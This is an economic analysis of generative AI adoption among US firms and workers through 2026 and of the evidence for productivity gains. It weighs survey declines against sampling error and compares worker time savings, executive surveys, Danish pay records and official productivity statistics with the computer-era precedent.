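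In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing AI use falling at large firms. In Willison's reconstruction of the chart, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees fell from a peak of around 14 percent that summer to about 12 percent. In November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen one percentage point to 11 percent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The article described the 11 percent as the share of Americans using AI at work, but the figure came from a survey of firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November.

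Chance could explain part of the fall in Apollo's chart. Large firms are about 2.2 percent of the Census sample, or roughly 440 of the 20,000 responses to each survey, and each point on the chart averages six surveys. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.9 percentage points (the standard error) between two separate averages of this size. A fall of two percentage points is a little more than twice that. But the chart has lines for seven sizes of firm, so at least one will fairly often dip that much by chance.

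In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question beyond the use of AI in production, so later figures can't be used to extend Apollo's chart. Under the broader question, the rate for large firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

The earlier fall may still have been real. Large firms may have dropped some pilots in production while their staff kept using chatbots for office work, which the old question largely didn't cover. S&P Global's figure on abandoned pilots fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, Apollo's chart showed a real setback for one kind of use but was a poor measure of overall AI use.

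Among firms of all sizes, adoption has sped up since the question changed. The rate rose by 0.5 percentage points a month between November 2025 and April 2026, and by 0.8 points a month over the next seven months. Whether this is faster than in 2025 is less clear. The old series gained 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, and the new one gained 7.7 in its first year. Relative to their starting levels, however, the old series grew by roughly 60 percent and the new one by 45 percent.

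### The fall in August 2026

The Real-Time Population Survey is the best reason to think adoption has stalled. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the figures up to May 2026, and the latest figure comes from Harvard University's tracker.

| Wave | Workers using generative AI for their job, percent | Change from previous wave, points |
|---|---|---|
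| August 2024 | 33.3 | no figure |
| November 2024 | 31.0 | -2.3 |
| February 2025 | 32.7 | +1.7 |
| May 2025 | 35.1 | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 37.4 | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | 40.7 | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 43.4 | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 45.2 | +1.8 |
| August 2026 | 40.5 | -4.7 |

The share of work hours spent using generative AI fell as well, from 6.3 to 5.3 percent.

A simple test shows whether chance could account for the fall in users. Recent waves included about 3,500 workers each. With a cautious figure of 3,200, the standard error of the difference between May and August is:

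√(0.452 × 0.548 / 3,200 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 3,200) = 0.012, or 1.2 points

The fall is nearly four times the standard error. But weighting makes survey estimates less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others'. If weighting doubled the variance, the standard error would be about 1.7 points and the fall would be 2.7 times that. A gap that large between two given waves would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The fall is also the largest of eight changes in the series, however, and the probability that at least one of eight would be that large by chance is about 6 percent.

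The earlier waves suggest that doubling the variance is too pessimistic. Every change from November 2024 to May 2026 was an increase of between 1.7 and 3.4 points, and results with a standard error of 1.7 points would usually vary more than that. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Summer holidays seem unlikely to explain the August dip, though teachers and office workers may have less use for a chatbot then. The survey question about using generative AI for one's job is not limited to the past week, and earlier August waves show no dip. Use rose between May and August 2025, and in 2024 it was higher in August than in November. Kemp reports that Gallup's rate also rose over the summer of 2025.

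The sample may have changed in ways that weighting can't correct, such as how interested respondents are in technology. But if less interested people had joined, use outside work should have fallen too. Overall use fell only from 62 percent of adults in May, according to Bick and colleagues, to 60.8 percent. About seven in ten adults under 65 have jobs, so if the missing 4.7 percent of workers had given up AI altogether, overall use would have fallen by more than three points. Whatever happened seems to have affected mainly the answers about work.

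Gallup's survey for the same month is the strongest evidence against a real decline. It found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, up from the 52 percent that Kemp reported for the second quarter. The share using it at least a few times a week rose from 30 to 32 percent. Gallup recruits its panel at random and surveyed more than 23,000 employees in both August 2025 and February 2026. With samples of that size, the standard error of a change would be about half a point before weighting, so a fall of nearly five points would be hard to miss. Gallup's question covers all kinds of AI, but few employees are likely to have dropped chatbots and taken up another kind of AI in the same three months.

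The August 2026 figure is therefore probably too low, though May's may also have been a little high. If use has kept growing at its earlier rate of about 2.4 points a quarter, the November wave should show about 50 percent. A second result near 40 percent would be much harder to explain by an unusual sample.

### A second survey with a decline

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. The share using generative AI at work rose sharply in early 2025, levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s percent, and declined late in the year. The Real-Time Population Survey, by contrast, recorded some of its fastest growth over the same months.

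Question wording can't explain the disagreement, because Hartley and colleagues copied several of Bick and colleagues' questions exactly, including the one about using generative AI for work. Hartley and colleagues used a different company's panel and included people over 65, but age limits that stay the same from wave to wave shouldn't reverse a trend.

The paper's estimates have also changed a great deal between versions. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave rates of 43.2 percent for March and April 2025 and 45.6 percent for June and July. In the 2026 version, use settles in the mid-to-high 30s after the early months of 2025, although its comparison of countries puts the US rate for that year at about 40 percent or more. Because the summer 2025 figure changed by several points between versions, a small decline in the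 same series is weak evidence that use fell.

Hartley and colleagues cite falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" as evidence of the decline. But people who use ChatGPT every day have little reason to search for it, and OpenAI's count of weekly users rose from 800 million to 900 million that winter.

### What firms planned and what they did

A halt in AI adoption might appear first in firms' plans. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the share of firms in the Census survey that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it six months later. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

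That accuracy is less impressive for the early years, when hardly any firms used AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. The share started at 3.7 percent, so firms expected about 4.6 percent, and the actual figure was 4.2 percent. They were off by less than half a percentage point even though they expected nearly twice as much growth as there was.

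Adoption then briefly exceeded firms' expectations before the two converged. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent did. Finance and professional services firms still underestimated the growth in their AI use. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge their own needs, but want a longer data series before concluding this.

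AI use has again exceeded firms' expectations. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau. By November, 25.0 percent were using it.

Executives expect much less growth over a longer horizon. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in a survey conducted between May and July 2026, firms in most of the seven countries covered expected their use of generative AI to fall over the next three years. Only a net 4 percent of firms expected to move from using no AI to using some. These forecasts may not be reliable, because the evidence that firms predict their AI use well covers only six months.

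Firms' plans to use AI have been a more reliable guide to what happened than their hopes for its effects. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with later changes in those firms' industries. Productivity grew relatively fast in industries where adopters had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where they had wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output growth showed no significant relative decline. But only 3.2 percent of firms used AI in those years, so even successful projects might not show up in industry-wide figures.

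### How high the curve might go

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that about 80 percent of US businesses would pay for AI by 2028. It fitted an S-curve to Ramp's data, adjusted for the mix of US industries, when the share was approaching 40 percent. More than a year of further data should have made the forecast easier to judge, but we still can't tell where the curve will level off.

Ramp's unadjusted figures of 41 percent for May 2025 and 55.9 percent for September 2026 show why. With the right steepness, r, a logistic curve with any ceiling above 55.9 percent can pass through both points. The table gives the results for three ceilings.

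| Ceiling, percent | r | November 2025 | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.96 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| 80 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 46.5 | 58.7 | 66.5 | 77.8 |

The actual share in November 2025 was 45 percent, slightly closer to the curve with the highest ceiling. But the three curves are little more than a point apart that month, and Ramp's index can easily be off by that much. They will still be about a point apart at the end of 2026. The gap won't reach five points, which might be enough to choose between the highest and lowest ceilings, until the autumn of 2027. It will be 14 points by the end of 2028.

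Epoch AI's 80 percent is therefore still possible, but only if the ceiling is close to 100 percent or growth doesn't slow as it would on the curve. If the index kept gaining 12.1 points a year, it would reach 83 percent by the end of 2028. The information sector's share, which was 80.0 percent in August and 79.9 percent in September, hints at a lower ceiling, though that is only one month's change. If even that sector stopped at 80, the figure for all businesses would presumably end up lower.

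The formula also assumes a fixed ceiling, but new AI products can raise it. A firm that saw no reason to pay for a chatbot in 2025 might pay for a coding agent in 2026. A curve fitted in November 2025, when the index was flat, could have put the ceiling at about 45 percent. A pause may only mean that most firms that want the current products have already bought them.

### More users, and little sign of more time per user

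The number of people and firms using AI is still growing. Growth among firms has sped up since 2025 in both the Census and Ramp data. Growth among workers may be slowing. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees who use AI rose by five points between August 2025 and February 2026, and by three points in the following six months. Employers may be catching up with their staff, as the share of employees who told Gallup that their organisation has integrated AI rose from 38 percent in late 2025 to 49 percent in August 2026.

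The evidence on how much each person uses AI is weaker. Dividing the share of all work hours spent using generative AI by the share of workers who use it for their job gives a rough estimate of the share of their own hours that users spend on it, if they work the same hours as everyone else. The work-hour figures come from the FRED Blog for May 2026 and from AI CERTs for August 2025.

| Wave | Share of all work hours, percent | Share of users' own hours, percent |
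|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4.1 | 13 |
| August 2025 | 5.7 | 15 |
| January to February 2026 | 5.2 | 12 |
| May 2026 | 6.3 | 14 |
| August 2026 | 5.3 | 13 |

The time each user spends has fluctuated without a clear trend. About two thirds of the fall in hours between May and August 2026 came from a drop in the number of users, so if that number was wrong, much of the fall was too. But even May's figure of 14 percent is no higher than August 2025's.

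Other measures of intensity of use have risen. Daily users have become a larger share of all users in Gallup's survey. The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers suggests that firms are buying more kinds of AI. Token use has risen much faster than the number of users, though agents account for much of that increase. But Ramp's customers spent 5.77 percent of their non-payroll budgets on AI in September 2026, slightly less than in August.

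More frequent use has not yet changed most workplaces much. Gallup found that in May 2026, only 14 percent of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

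## Productivity: from minutes saved to national statistics

Generative AI can save an employee time without changing how the workplace runs. For the economy to gain, the employee has to use that time to produce something of value, or the employer has to get the same work done in fewer hours. The evidence of gains is weaker for firms and the economy than for individual workers. Workers report clear savings, most executives report no effect on their firms, and official US productivity growth has picked up for reasons that economists dispute.

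### How much time workers say they save

Since November 2024, the Real-Time Population Survey has asked people who used generative AI for work in the previous week to estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In the first wave, 33.2 percent said an hour or less, 26.4 percent two hours, 20.0 percent three, and 20.4 percent four or more. Bick and colleagues divided each answer by the hours that person had worked and found an average saving of 5.4 percent, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. With non-users counted as saving no time, the saving was 1.4 percent of all work hours.

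Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that generative AI was saving 2.2 percent of all work hours by May 2026. That month, 39.2 percent of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, so these users saved an average of about 5.5 percent of their hours (2.17 / 39.2). That average was almost the same in 2024, so nearly all the growth in total savings since then came from additional users. According to Harvard University's tracker, the latest figure, for August 2026, is 2.1 percent, or about 50 minutes a week for the average full-time worker.

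People may misjudge how much they would have got done in a week without AI. In METR's first coding trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them slower. But the survey average is in line with other experiments. Bick and colleagues calculate that an hour spent using generative AI produces the same output as 1.33 hours without it, and the average gain in several randomised experiments was 27 percent.

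Those experiments may themselves overstate how much AI helps with ordinary work. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that they usually test narrow, well-defined tasks, and that participants are often trained and told to use the tool. A study of 5,172 customer-support agents doing their normal jobs found that AI raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14 to 15 percent.

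Danish workers also report smaller savings. The first version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study found an average of 3 percent, even though it covered only occupations that chatbots can readily help with. If American users saved 3 percent of their time instead of 5.4, their total savings for August would be about 1.2 percent of all hours.

The Census Bureau's household survey also asks about time saved. CBS News reports that a quarter of employees who used AI at work said it saved them less than an hour, 15 percent said three hours and 15 percent said four. CBS describes these as savings per task, savings that seem implausibly large for most office work, and we can't convert the answers into a share of working hours without knowing how many tasks people did.

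### From hours to output

To estimate what the saved hours could be worth, Bick and colleagues use a standard production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1-α)

Here Y is the economy's output, K is its capital, such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. A stands for everything else that affects efficiency, and 1-α is labour's share of production costs.

L isn't a simple count of hours. The model assumes that wages reflect productivity, so an hour worked by someone who earns twice the average counts as two. Saved hours count as if people had worked that much longer:

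ΔL / L = (sum of hours saved × wage) / (sum of hours worked × wage)

For November 2024 this comes to 1.9 percent, more than the unweighted 1.4 percent, because AI users earn more than other workers. The model holds capital and A constant, so each 1 percent of extra labour raises output by only 1-α percent. For 1-α, Bick, Blandin and Deming take 0.57 from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who adjusted labour's share for exposure to AI:

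ΔY / Y = 0.57 × 1.9 percent = 1.1 percent

If the wage gap between users and non-users hasn't changed, the weighted saving for August 2026 is 2.1 × 1.9 / 1.4 = 2.9 percent, and output rises by 0.57 × 2.9, or about 1.6 percent. If firms eventually added capital in proportion to the extra labour, output would rise by the full 2.9 percent.

The 1.6 percent is a one-off gain in the level of output that has built up over almost four years, so it amounts to about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year since ChatGPT's launch. The estimated gain rose from 1.1 percent in November 2024 to 1.6 percent in August 2026, or about 0.3 points a year. Acemoglu's own forecast was lower, at 0.7 percent over ten years. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much AI speeds up each task and how many tasks people use it for.

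### Where saved time can disappear

The calculation assumes that workers spend every saved hour producing more. Bick and colleagues warn that employees whose managers don't know they use AI may take the time off instead, which benefits them but doesn't raise output. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they used the saved time for other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks, though some workers may be reluctant to admit to idling even in an anonymous survey. About 30 percent spent longer on the task that AI had sped up, which may improve the work in ways that output figures don't measure.

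AI also creates work. Among the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35 percent involved checking AI output for quality or compliance with rules. Teachers mentioned detecting homework written by AI, and 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them more to do. Asking only users how much time they saved misses this extra work for non-users.

Even when people produce more, the extra output may not be worth much. Imas cites a study in which the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. In a five-month trial, 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received either an AI business adviser or a standard guide. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while weaker ones lost 8 to 10 percent.

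The best-known productivity series covers businesses, which produce about 77 percent of US GDP, but excludes government and nonprofit institutions, so it can't capture gains there. For example, it wouldn't change if AI halved the time that every state-school teacher spends on lesson plans.

### What executives see

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Working with central banks helped them get busy executives to respond. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, most often to generate text, and larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use it. Three quarters of executives expected their firms to use it within three years. More than two thirds of executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours.

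More than 90 percent of the executives surveyed said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not changed productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. These answers make large gains at most firms very unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against small gains, because an executive could hardly distinguish a 1 or 2 percent improvement from the ordinary ups and downs of sales over three years.

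The same executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that over the whole period it will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. US executives expect a total productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. US employees asked the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

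Business leaders have overestimated AI's effects before. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later. In 2026 the share expecting cuts over the next year rose to 39 percent.

A more encouraging study, which Imas also summarises, covered more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. It found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, and by more at firms that spent more on training. The study tried to separate cause from effect by matching European firms with similar American ones. But much of the AI in use over those years was older than ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

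### Danish earnings and hours

Pay records avoid the problem of asking people to judge AI's effects. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their 2024 survey to monthly official records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They then compared how users and non-users had fared since ChatGPT's launch:

effect = (users after - users before) - (non-users after - non-users before)

If users' pay rose from 110 to 115 and similar non-users' pay rose from 100 to 105, the effect would be zero, because users already earned 10 more before chatbots arrived.

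The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages are close to zero. The first version of the study, from 2025, ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent, and the newest, from March 2026, rules out effects larger than 2 percent. The result also holds for daily users, for people who reported large productivity gains and for workers whose employers invested in chatbots. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect. Encouraging chatbot use made no difference to employment or the total wage bill at workplaces.

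Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the US, where some economists suspect AI is a cause. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that this employment fell no more at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This makes it less likely that firms' own use of AI caused the Danish decline.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They are too few to affect average earnings, and people often change jobs for higher pay anyway, so AI may explain little of their faster earnings growth.

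Productivity may still have risen. If users saved 3 percent of their time and employers passed on a third of that gain as higher wages, pay would rise by 1 percent, which is too little for the newest estimates to rule out. Employers could also have kept the whole gain as profit, but the study's data on firms' revenue end in 2022, too early to check. Its pay records end before AI agents became common.

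### The official figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) calculates labour productivity by dividing an index of business output by an index of hours worked. The headline series excludes farms. Quarterly growth is expressed as an annual rate, so 4.9 percent means output per hour grew by about 1.2 percent in three months.

The annual figures and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, the figure for the first quarter of 2026 from its June release, and the earlier figure for the last quarter of 2025 from its March release. The later figure for that quarter comes from FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

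| Period | Earlier figure, percent | Later figure, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | no figure | 0.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Productivity growth in the latest quarter was the highest since 2020, but productivity was only 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

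### The case that AI is already visible

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the gains from AI had begun to show in productivity statistics. Revised data showed about 403,000 fewer new jobs than first reported, while GDP still seemed to be growing at 3.7 percent a year, so output per worker was rising. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

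Jason Furman, a former White House economist, had doubted that AI was affecting the national figures, but changed his mind in March. By then, productivity was 2.2 percent above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic, and studies of individual businesses had also found gains. Imas, who had said that the benefits were not yet visible in national data, began to see signs of them the same month, but adds that this isn't the final word.

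The data behind these judgements soon weakened. On March 5, when Furman wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth over the year to the end of 2025 at 2.8 percent. By March 24 the figure was 2.5 percent, as FloorDaily reports, and growth in the following quarter was close to zero. The strong third quarter of 2026 has since strengthened the case again, so conclusions based on single quarters would have changed twice within the year.

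### Rival explanations

The timing doesn't fit AI well. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when workers reported smaller savings than they do now, and more slowly in 2025, when use at work was rising quickly. The official breakdown of growth points the same way:

growth in output per hour = total factor productivity + capital per hour + composition of the workforce

Total factor productivity is the growth that remains after accounting for capital and workers' skills and experience. Time saved by AI should appear there, because the official count of hours doesn't change when people get more done in the same working day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that total factor productivity's contribution to growth fell from 1.5 percentage points in 2024 to 0.8 in 2025, while capital's fell from 1.1 to 0.9. Some of that capital must be data centres and other AI equipment, but its contribution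 reflects the investment boom more than any gain among people using chatbots.

Much of the quarterly movement in productivity growth is probably noise. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first half of 2025 and 4.9 percent in the third quarter. It also mentions tariff policy that year, and firms that rush to import goods before a tariff can distort measured output for a quarter or two. AI use changed far too little over those months to explain the swing.

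The pickup is also too large for AI alone to explain. Productivity growth averaged 2.5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, one percentage point above its 2007 to 2019 rate. The time savings workers report would account for about 0.4 points of that difference if every saved hour became output, so AI's true contribution is probably smaller. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, put AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth in 2025 at 0.01 points, according to Imas.

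AI may well be adding a few tenths of a percentage point to growth, but the national figures can't yet confirm it, because revisions alone changed the growth estimates for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each.

### How long computers took

In 1987, six years after IBM released its PC, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by about 3 percent a year for the next decade. Computers therefore took about 14 years from their mass-market launch to produce a surge, part of which came from the industries that made computers and chips rather than the offices that used them.

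What this precedent implies for AI depends on when the clock starts.

| Clock starts when | Computers | Years until 1995 | Same delay for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enthusiasts can use it | 1977 | 18 | 2038, counting from GPT-3 |
| Mass-market launch | 1981 | 14 | 2036 |
| About 40 percent of workers use it | 1991 | 4 | 2030 |

The last row adjusts for how quickly people took up generative AI. If productivity depends on how many workers use a technology, a surge could come by about 2030. If it depends on how long firms need to reorganise, quick uptake by individuals makes less difference, and 2036 is the better estimate. One earlier technology can't show which is right, and computers themselves became much cheaper and more widely networked in the years before 1995.

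Measured from launch, generative AI in late 2026 is where the PC was in 1985, two years before Solow's remark. If AI is following the same course, we should not yet see a marked effect on productivity.

### Investment that hides the gains

One explanation for the delay is that reorganisation reduces output before increasing it. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 1,000 units a week, and it takes five of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 950 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. The improved way of working that the five employees are developing is valuable, but the statistics don't count it as output.

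If all 100 employees later return to production and make 1,100 units, measured productivity rises by 16 percent (1,100 / 950), although the firm is only 10 percent better off than when it started. Measured productivity thus understates progress at first and overstates it later, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve. For computer hardware and software, they estimated that counting the hidden investment would raise the level of total factor productivity by 15.9 percent.

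There is some evidence of such investment in AI. In Denmark, building chatbots into a workplace's routines was the most common kind of new AI-related task, at 26 percent of the total. But Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of US firms using generative AI told the Census Bureau they had changed nothing about the business to use it. Fifteen percent had trained existing staff, another 15 percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills.

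Given these numbers, it seems unlikely that reorganisation is hiding most of AI's benefits. In the production function above, investment could cancel out the whole estimated gain only if workers spent all their saved time reorganising. A few large firms may be investing on that scale, but most adopters seem to have bought a tool without changing how they work.

The J-curve can also fit almost any result. In early 2026, Humlum and Vestergaard cited it to explain why chatbots had not yet affected Danish earnings and hours, while Brynjolfsson cited it to explain why American productivity was already rising. Each explanation could be right for its own country, but the theory is useful only if someone measures the investment and specifies a date by which the returns should appear.

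The Danish data could help test this explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard know which workplaces were encouraging chatbot use, training staff and buying company versions in 2024. If those investments were building up hidden value, later revenue data should show output per hour at these workplaces rising above that of similar ones. If no gap has appeared by the early 2030s, the explanation will have failed for the firms where it was most likely to hold. It would also fail if spending on reorganisation levelled off across the economy and productivity still didn't rise, because that investment would no longer be masking the gains.
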